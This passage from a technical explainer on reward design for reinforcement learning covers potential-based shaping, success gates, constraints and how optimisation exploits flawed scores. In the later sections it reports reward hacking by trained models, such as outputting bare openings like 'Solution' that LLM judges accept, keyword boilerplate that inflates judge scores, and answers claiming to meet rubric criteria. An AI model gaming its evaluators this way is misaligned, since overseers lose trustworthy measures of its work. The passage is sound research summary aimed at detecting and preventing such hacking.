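to the return, so agents get credit for progress along the way. Zhao and colleagues note that this gives up the guarantee about the best policy. Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.9. One attempt jumps to a potential of 0.8 with its first action and then stalls forever. Another makes no visible progress until its 20th action, which completes the task. The first attempt's opening action gets a return of about 0.73 and the second's only 0.22. With ρ = 1, the figures would be 0 and 1.64.

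The method achieved higher success rates than GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. The gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points across all six combinations of agent and simulator. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the potentials, because the new method also gave each step its own credit instead of one value for the whole attempt, and its milestones came from a successful expert run of each task.

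### A potential with the wrong sign

The theorem holds for any potential, including one that falls as the agent approaches the goal. For the robot three steps from the door with γ = 0.9, the rewards for walking straight there would be:

| Step | Task reward only | Potentials 0, 0.3, 0.6 | Potentials 0, −0.3, −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Second | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Third, reaching the door | 1 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
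| Discounted return | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Walking to the door is the best policy in all three columns. But with the reversed potential, a robot that has not yet found the door gets a negative reward for each step forward and 0 for pausing at the start, so it learns to stay there. Only random exploration will take it far enough to discover the 1.60.

Many algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the future return. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as including the potential in the initial Q-values. A reversed potential therefore acts like a wrong first guess, which the learner has to correct through experience.

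That correction can take longer than the training run. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, tested several potentials in the mountain-car task. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first back away from the goal to gain speed. One potential, which the researchers knew to be flawed, rewarded movement to the right, towards the goal. Another rewarded height. The car received −1 per step, so a score closer to 0 is better. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes.

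| Potential | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −784.7 | −185.1 |
| Position to the right | −378.5 | −290.3 |
| Height | −594.2 | −182.3 |
| Vote between the policies for right and height | −330.6 | −180.2 |

The flawed potential halved the time to the goal at first, but by the end it was adding about 105 steps per episode. With enough training, all these policies should become equally good. The car chose its actions at random while learning, so the potentials could not affect where it explored. In ordinary training they would, which could make a good potential more useful and a bad one more harmful.

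### Potentials from a small vision-language model

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko use a VLM's choices between images to learn a potential. Their method, VLM-PBRS, trains a preference model using the same cycle as RL-VLM-F, but makes one VLM call per comparison instead of two. It requests 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in a run of a million steps. Requesting 10 or 40 at a time made little difference, but requesting 5 was consistently worst.

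The preference model gives each image a score r(s), which the program converts into a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))), or 0 if s ends the episode

The sigmoid keeps the potential Φ(s) between 0 and 0.9. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the combined reward for that step is 1 − Φ(s), which is at least 0.1. Without the sigmoid, a state with a potential of 3 would make that reward −2. Finishing would still be the best policy, because waiting there forever gives −0.03 per step, for a discounted return of −3. But an agent that tried both would at first see a loss of 2 for finishing and only 0.03 for waiting.

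The program recalculates the stored rewards after each update, as in RL-VLM-F, so each stored step uses the same version of the potential for both of its states.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on four robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many distracting objects. The VLMs, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, each ran on a single graphics card. The comparison agents received the task reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, or the task reward plus the preference model's score, which is RL-VLM-F with a task reward added. They ran each method five times per task.

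To measure the VLM's accuracy, the researchers took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the VLM compare every pair in both orders. A VLM that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct choices | VLM-PBRS, compared with task reward only | Preference score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
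| Open window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Could fall below task reward only |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Could fall below task reward only |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |

With only the task reward, many runs never reached the goal and so received no reward. In the button and window tasks, all VLM-PBRS runs approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. They even learned the button task faster than agents trained with the hand-written reward, which used exact positions but was not potential-based. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable.

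Adding the preference score directly helped on the window task, where the VLM's choices were barely better than chance, but hurt on the burner task, where 70% were correct. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a score is safe to add. The agent cannot have caused this harm by prolonging episodes, because every episode ran for a fixed number of steps and the agent earned 1 for each step that the object was in place. For the same reason, the experiments did not test whether a potential protects against endless episodes, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

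Much of the VLM's inaccuracy came from a bias toward the second image. It chose the second image in 94% of the window comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders. When it chooses the second image in both orders, the choices contradict each other and pull the two images' scores together. This makes the potential flatter, so it gives less guidance, but it does not consistently point the wrong way.

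To study label errors directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM in the door task with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. Agents learned faster than with the task reward alone once 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, agents did worse at first but still learned the task, and eventually did better than agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that the wrong potential may have increased exploration. That may not happen in a larger environment, where an agent could avoid the goal for its entire training run.

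### What a potential cannot do

In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) also turned a language model's advice into potentials and found that agents learned significantly faster in two game-like environments. They warn that a bad potential can slow learning. The theorem describes the best policy, which a training run may never reach.

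The guarantee also does not hold for a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. With a five-step horizon, γ⁵Φ(s₅) remains in the sum and affects which plan the planner chooses. A good potential can compensate for the short horizon, but a bad one can make the planner choose a worse motion.

For the polite robot, the guarantee prevents the semantic term from making the detour the better route. If the potential is low near people, the robot loses reward when it approaches a group and regains it when it leaves, so pushing through reduces its total reward by almost nothing. The short route keeps its lead of 0.087 over the detour at any value of λ. A term meant to change the robot's goal therefore needs another form.

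### Paying only for success

A designer can make the semantic term depend on the outcome:

r = r(task) + g × λf

The gate g is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, or rises gradually with the quality of the result. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a project that needed such a gate. It trained a language model to answer questions using a search tool. The first version of the reward was a weighted sum:

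reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measures how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, and the three penalties discourage excessive, repeated and malformed searches. Ordinary code computes all five terms, but a reward that added scores from a language model would have the same structure.

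Each term in this sum adds to the reward whether or not the answer is correct. After 1,000 training steps, the reward was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers running past the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. The project's early comparisons used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the exact size of the accuracy drop is uncertain.

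The new version multiplied the other terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + g × (the four other terms), where g = F1 / (1 + exp(−F1))

The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a wrong answer gets 0.6 from the other terms and a half-right answer gets nothing from them. The weighted sum gives the wrong answer a higher reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5. With the gate, the wrong answer gets 0 and the half-right answer still gets 0.5.

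Small enough weights keep the other terms from outweighing a correct answer, but they also make those terms less useful. Verma's argument that changing the weights would only have moved the problem is therefore not always true. The practical advantage of a smooth gate is that nearly correct answers earn partial credit. Verma prefers a smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the learning algorithm does not need to differentiate the reward.

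In a comparison run without the gate, the agent kept learning but did worse. An agent trained on F1 alone made many unnecessary searches and then collapsed. The evidence for the individual terms is weaker because the run without grounding ran out of memory, the run without the cost penalty stopped early, and Verma had not yet started the run without the redundancy penalty.

A gate fails if the agent almost never succeeds, because the gate stays closed and the reward is sparse. Verma suggests training on examples first, or giving partial credit, until some attempts succeed. A gate can also do harm if the penalties that apply once it opens are too large. With the formula above, a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one if the other terms sum to less than about −1.37.

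Gating does not stop an agent from delaying success if the semantic reward grows with time. Suppose the door robot collects a score of 0.25 at every step, and the program adds the total to the reward on arrival. With γ = 0.99, the return for arriving after N steps is 0.99ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 + 0.25N), which is highest at about 95 steps, even if the door is only 10 steps away. Using the average score instead of the total removes this incentive.

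### One-time bonuses

A one-time bonus pays for a milestone only when the agent first reaches it in an episode. For a continuous progress estimate p, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, use

reward = max(best p so far, current p) − best p so far

If progress ranges from 0 to 1, these progress rewards sum to at most 1, however long the episode lasts, and a controller that repeats a loop gets nothing more from them after the first pass.

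The bonus can still change the best route. If the door robot passes a milestone at step 10 of its 20-step detour, a bonus above about 0.096 gives the detour a higher return than the 10-step route. The formula also does not penalise lost progress. A robot that picks up a cup and then drops it keeps the reward, but would lose it under a potential-based term.

A single wrong progress estimate can cause both a false reward and a missing one. In an example from Yong and colleagues, a VLM's successive estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The third estimate gives the robot a reward of 0.8 for progress it did not make, and the robot then receives no reward for real progress up to 0.9. Their program compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discards isolated peaks. This comparison requires later frames, so the program can correct the rewards only after the robot has finished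 collecting a batch of experience.

### Shrinking the weight to zero

Another approach is to reduce the semantic term's weight during training:

r = r(task) + λₖf, with λₖ falling to 0

Here k counts training steps. Once the weight reaches 0, only the task reward remains, so the optimal policy is again the one that is best for the task. According to Forbes and colleagues, one such method, PIES, grew out of the failure of an earlier attempt to convert any added reward into a potential. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that this conversion protected only the first action of an episode, and proposed PIES as a replacement. Forbes and colleagues note that a drawback of PIES is that the agent gets no help during the last part of training.

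The schedule for lowering λ also matters. With a constant score of 0.25, λ must fall below about 0.04 before finishing becomes better than loitering. If λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, loitering remains the best policy for the first 960,000. An agent that has spent that long learning to avoid the goal may then rarely reach it, and a sparse task reward provides no learning signal until it does.

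Yong and colleagues switch their VLM reward off much sooner. They use it for only the first 200,000 of 20 or 50 million steps, to train a network that predicts future returns. The early estimates act as a first guess, much like the starting values in Wiewiora's proof. Together with the task reward, this raised success at fetching objects from 65.2% to 68.0%, and at finding an object from a description of its use, such as "something I can sit on", from 79.7% to 89.0%.

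### Setting a limit instead of a weight

The building's owner may find it easier to say how polite the robot must be than how much reward politeness is worth. A constraint expresses this directly. If C is the expected amount of some harm, such as the number of times the robot cuts in front of people, the task is to

maximise G, subject to C ≤ d

where d is the limit. A common method converts this into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which acts as a weight that training adjusts:

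G − μ(C − d)

The multiplier is never negative. After each round of training, the program updates it with a small step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

If harm exceeds the limit, μ rises and the penalty grows. If harm is below the limit, μ falls and the agent can pay more attention to the task. The sign in front of μ depends on what the number measures and on whether the optimiser maximises or minimises:

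| | Harm C must not exceed d | Politeness P must be at least p |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised return G | G − μ(C − d) | G + μ(P − p) |
| Minimised cost J | J + μ(C − d) | J − μ(P − p) |

For the politeness limit, the update must add η(p − P) to μ so that μ rises when the robot is too rude. With the sign reversed, μ falls to 0 when the robot is rude and grows without bound when it is polite.

A limit on an average can also allow behaviour the owner did not want. Suppose the short route has a politeness rating of 0.2, the detour has 0.8 and the required average is 0.5. The two routes are equally good at μ = 0.087 / 0.6 ≈ 0.15. Below that value the robot pushes through people and μ rises, and above it the robot goes around them and μ falls, so training can keep switching between the two routes. A robot that pushes through on every second trip meets the required average exactly, and it reaches the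 door sooner on average than one that always takes the detour.

A planner can apply a limit to each plan separately. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared two planners for simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. One subtracted a large penalty from a plan's reward for each predicted violation. The other discarded every plan with a predicted violation and chose the plans with the highest reward from the rest. If every plan had a predicted violation, it chose those with the fewest. The table gives the average number of violations in the first 10,000 steps of training.

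| Task | Penalty in the reward | Unsafe plans discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 184 | 16 |
| Point robot, harder course | 746 | 231 |
| Car, easier course | 104 | 7 |
| Car, harder course | 578 | 96 |

Both planners used the same learned models of the robot and its hazards. They repeatedly sampled 500 plans and based the next batch on the best 12. When fewer than 12 were safe, the first planner filled the remaining places with unsafe plans, which shifted the next batch towards the hazards. The second planner used only the safe plans. It earned slightly less task reward, partly because the fastest route often led through the hazards.

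Liu and colleagues also tested methods that learn a policy without planning, including one with a Lagrange multiplier. Under tight limits, these methods performed much worse on the task. In all these experiments the simulator returned 0 or 1 for violations, so the limit had a clear meaning. With a VLM score, the designer must first check which values the model can produce. If CLIP similarity never exceeds 0.4, for example, the robot cannot meet a required average of at least 0.5. The multiplier would then keep rising until the task reward hardly mattered, and the robot would mainly maximise its similarity to the text description.

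## What optimisation does to a flawed score

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the score is wrong, but with most other ways of combining reward terms, the best policy depends on how accurate the score is. Researchers usually test a score on recorded behaviour, where it may be right almost every time. Training then changes the behaviour, because the agent repeats whatever scored well. It therefore moves towards states where the score is too high, including states that rarely appear in the recordings.

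### How a rare error becomes common

A very simple optimiser samples several attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of a robot's attempts succeed and score 1, and 79% fail and score 0. The score is wrong only for the remaining 1%, which fail but score 1.2, perhaps because the arm hides the object from the camera.

| Attempts sampled | Average score of the attempt kept | Chance that it succeeded |
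|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 81% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.20 | 0.7% |

Choosing from ten attempts helps a great deal. Choosing from 500 almost always picks the faulty kind, while the average score keeps rising.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares this kind of selection with training and with automatic prompt rewriting, and concludes that the harm depends on which behaviours the error favours. If the faulty attempts scored 0.9 instead of 1.2, the best of 500 would be a real success almost every time. Adding the same constant to every score would not change which attempt is selected, because each attempt gets only one score.

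*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high reward usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Independent noise averages out over many attempts, but a bias towards long answers, for example, raises the agent's reward every time it writes one.

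### Reversed videos and falls from cliffs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this problem in agents that followed written instructions in three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, for which they wrote 97 instructions; a Minigrid task, in which the agent visits objects in a set order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent received the task reward plus the cosine similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction. One reward model, Pixl2R, used only the latest frame, and the other, ELLM-, used the change over recent frames. Both used versions of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on expert play.

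The researchers first took videos that matched their instructions and altered one or the other so that they no longer matched:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Reverse the video | Climbing down a ladder, played backwards |
| Negate the instruction | "Do not climb down the ladder" |
| Swap the order | The video shows A then B, and the text asks for B then A |
| Remove a part | The video shows only A, and the text asks for A then B |

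The altered pairs still got high scores, even though fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples. A score that ignores order is dangerous for an instruction such as "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance".

During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected false rewards across large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. These rewards also affected later instructions, because the program moved on to the next instruction once the agent had collected a total reward of 2.0 for the current one, whether or not the agent had carried it out.

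The comparison agent used DEIR, which adds a reward for new observations and does not use language. Each score combines one agent's success rates over all the instructions.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |

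Agents trained with the language rewards did worse than agents trained with no added reward. Most of the difference comes from Minigrid and Crafter, because all four agents did badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

Ordinary validation would not have predicted the result in Crafter. In validation, 98% of the pairs that the ELLM- model accepted were genuine matches. But those pairs were based on expert play, and an agent still learning does many things that no expert would.

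### False rewards and missed rewards

A model that supplies rewards can err by rewarding behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction (a false positive) or by failing to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm because they can draw the agent away from the goal, whereas an agent whose successes are all missed still has its task reward and any novelty reward.

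One experiment tested this without a VLM, using simulated reward models built from exact positions in Montezuma's Revenge. The agents also received a novelty reward, this time from a method called RND.

| Simulated language reward | Learning, area under the curve | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None, as if the model missed every success | 0.550 | 100% |
| Accurate | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
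| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last case, agents followed the final instruction and kept walking left towards the door without first fetching the key. They could still have earned the maximum reward by completing every step, so they failed because they got stuck early in training.

A second test either removed some deserved rewards or added false ones, and the false rewards again did more harm. The comparison was uneven, because one version removed x% of the rewarded places while the other added a reward of 0.1 at x% of all places on the map, a much larger number.

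The theoretical argument treats the score as an estimate h(s) of the return still available from state s. If the goal is worth +1 and is n steps away, the best possible return is roughly γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. If a model wrongly accepts an instruction, the goal might seem 10 steps away when it is really 30. With γ = 0.95, the estimate would be 0.60 and the true value 0.21.

Huang and colleagues then apply an existing theorem that limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one. One part of this limit grows when h is too low. The other disappears if h is suitably pessimistic, but a single overestimate can bring it back. It then grows with the time the agent spends in overrated states, and overrating a state encourages the agent to go there. A higher limit allows a larger loss but doesn't prove that one occurs, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers also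 acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

### BiMI, a more cautious reward

Their remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the similarity with a reward that the agent can collect only once per instruction:

reward = max(1[p(l|τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

Here p(l|τ) is the model's score for instruction l given the agent's recent behaviour τ. The bracket equals 1 if that score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise, and q is set so that about 90% of genuine matches pass. The second term, p(l), is the fraction of steps at which the previous version of the policy passed the same test. A match on an instruction that passed at 5% of steps therefore gives a reward of 0.95, while a match on one that passed at 80% of steps gives 0.20, because a signal that common is probably wrong.

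| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, single payment without subtracting p(l) | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Relative to the flawed language rewards, BiMI raised scores by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Compared with DEIR alone, the combination of Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR scored 53% higher in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and 44% lower in Crafter.

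In Crafter, BiMI without DEIR did 15% worse than the original reward for Pixl2R and 12% worse for ELLM-. The agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and subtracting p(l) reduces the reward for these actions. A high p(l) can mean that the model is wrong or that the agent has learned a useful habit, and the formula lowers the reward in both cases.

### A newer model and a nut that never reaches the peg

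VLMs newer than CLIP can also mislead an agent. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model supplied the reward by judging at every step whether a simulated robot arm had placed a nut on a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

To measure the errors, the researchers cut three expert demonstrations into clips ending at every possible moment. Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses the same clips to improve the instruction in the VLM's prompt without changing the VLM.

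| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Can in container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut on peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With the original instruction, the VLM was about nine times as likely to accept an unfinished clip as a finished one, even though its false positive rate was only 5.3%. If nine in ten clips were unfinished, it would still judge 85% of them correctly.

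Demo2Reward has a second VLM rewrite the instruction. This VLM receives a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips. The program keeps the new instruction only if it raises

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

A perfect instruction would score 1.01, and one that made the scorer reject everything would score 1.00. The search rarely recovered once it found a reject-everything instruction, so the researchers ran ten searches of 100 rewrites each and kept the best result. The final instruction for the first nut task is to check whether the nut sits fully on the peg with no visible gap. Another instruction works even though it calls a blue stick red, apparently because this matches how the VLM interprets the scene.

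With the new instruction for the square nut, the scorer missed most successes, yet the robot learned the task better than before. This supports the view that false positives are worse than false negatives. In Meta-World, success rates rose by up to 40%. A real robot arm putting a lid on a pot did about as well as with a hand-written success test, and about 20% better than with the original instruction.

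A larger scorer, with 32 billion parameters, gave no substantial improvement and sometimes led to worse policies. RoboReward produced no working policies on these tasks, possibly because it had been trained on videos of real robots. The zero false positive rates call for some caution because they come from the same expert demonstrations that the program used to choose the instructions, and experts rarely fail in the ways a learning robot does.

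### Larger models under training

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the model being trained instead of the scorer. They trained VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using rewards from simple rules. A separate VLM with 235 billion parameters judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it classed as reward hacking.

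| What the reward checks | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer, with a strong bias towards refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Keywords from a reference answer as well | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Keywords for visual evidence as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but the choice of reward also mattered, since the 4B model hacked less often with the second reward than the 32B model did with the first. Under the first reward, the 32B model's answers were worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of comparisons. Ambiguous questions made hacking more common, raising the smallest model's rate under the first reward to 48.1%.

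Some of this behaviour was new. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward rose during training than among all answers, so training was favouring hacking.

The third reward did worse than the second at every size, because a model could earn it by naming objects without using the image properly. In a separate test on charts, a VLM checked the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that added evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. But the two tests differ in task as well as in check, and the VLM that checked the evidence was also the study's evaluator.

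### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models now often judge other language models' outputs during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure discovered when one such training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and returned "yes" or "no". The model being trained began to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them as correct.

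The researchers then gave ten such empty answers, including a single colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
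| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted empty answers five times as often. Close agreement on ordinary answers therefore did not protect against accepting empty ones. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced agreement with people and rejection of empty answers.

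To train Master-RM, a repaired judge, the researchers took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences "no" and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test answers was in the new data, so the judge had learned something general about empty openings. But a model in training can try far more than ten such answers, and phrases similar to the known ones also fooled GPT-4o.

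Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote lowered the acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general questions, where a judge often cannot assess an answer without the question.

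Later work found subtler versions of the same problem. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earn credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the judge's criteria. A keyword search found such answers, and a judge graded them again, this time quoting the text that supported each criterion. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks for 41% of the prompts, so the judge's scores could no longer be used to rank them.

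A system can exploit a judge without any change to a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrote prompts exploited the judge's bias towards certain keywords by starting every explanation with boilerplate full of them. Wahi reports a case in which copying a judge's vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

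### More accurate judges and better policies

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better judge helps. They trained a 7B model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

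At each stage, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied were rejected by the whole panel. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on scientific ones. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

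The better judge also produced a better policy. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the better judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. *RoboReward* likewise found that more accurate reward models led to more successful robots.

### When errors are harmless or helpful

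Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, challenge the assumption that every error in a reward does harm. They analysed policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the push that an output y receives during training is

push = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. Outputs with above-average rewards gain probability, and common outputs move faster than rare ones.

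Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad output gets the wrong reward but still scores below average, it usually loses probability anyway. If an output is very unlikely at the start, its reward hardly affects training, but the initial probability required for this shrinks exponentially with the length of the training run. The false rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are not errors of this second kind, because an agent that explores at random falls off cliffs often from the beginning.

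Other errors can help. This example uses the rewards from one of the study's experiments, with invented probabilities:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Push | Reward with error | Push with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0015 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Mediocre | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0.3774 | −1 | −0.0006 |
| All others | 0.699 | −1 | −0.3789 | −1 | −0.0014 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output gains about 260 times as fast as the best one. The policy soon produces little else and may take a very long time to switch to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. If the mediocre output wrongly gets −1, only the best output gains. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs with no features in common. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar, learning the mediocre one can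 help the policy learn the best one.

In a further test of the idea, a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to follow two instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In that case, rewarding only answers that followed both could teach both. Partial credit worked better in *RoboReward*, but the two results are compatible, because a robot at the start of training may never succeed completely and would then earn no reward without partial credit.

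Shang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the improvement it produces, training four language models with 13 reward models each. They also tried an adjusted measure of accuracy that ignores errors on outputs scoring below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. The much stronger correlation in *RoboReward* came from versions of a single VLM, so accuracy may predict improvement better among similar scorers than across unrelated ones.

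### An accurate score for the wrong objective

Sometimes a score is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, an accurate simulated reward rewarded the agent for following an expert's route over a ladder and a conveyor belt. An agent given only a novelty reward found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, and it learned to reach the exit faster than an agent given only the accurate reward. Agents given both rewards learned fastest, so the expert's route was useful guidance even though it wasn't the best plan.

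In Crafter, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond. The list did not cover what to do when zombies attack. Even a perfect judge of whether the agent was following the list would have rewarded the agent for continuing with it when it should have defended itself. This gap in the instructions explains part of the poor results in Crafter, and BiMI could not correct it.

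Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of fault in their rubrics. With the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators who judged overall quality without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in the data had a positive weight, so answers could earn points for added material but no criterion deducted points for faults. The evaluators without a rubric were also language models, so people may not share their preference.

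The judge was applying the rubric as written, so a more accurate judge would not have corrected this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. The paper contrasts this approach with *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly omits criteria at each training step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Omitting criteria makes any particular one harder to exploit, but it cannot add a requirement missing from the rubric.

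## Checks before and during training

Faults in a semantic term rarely stop a program, so developers have to test for them. Each test finds some faults and misses others.

| Fault | Test that finds it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Scoring a few labelled good and bad states | Watching the total reward |
| Wrong offset | Computing the return of whole trajectories | Scoring single states |
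| Wrong scale | Computing whole returns, logging each term | Scoring single states |
| Missing input | Counting the inputs that arrive | Any test that supplies the input by hand |
| False positives | Trying out exploits, tracking an independent outcome | Scoring expert behaviour |

### Testing the sign on labelled states

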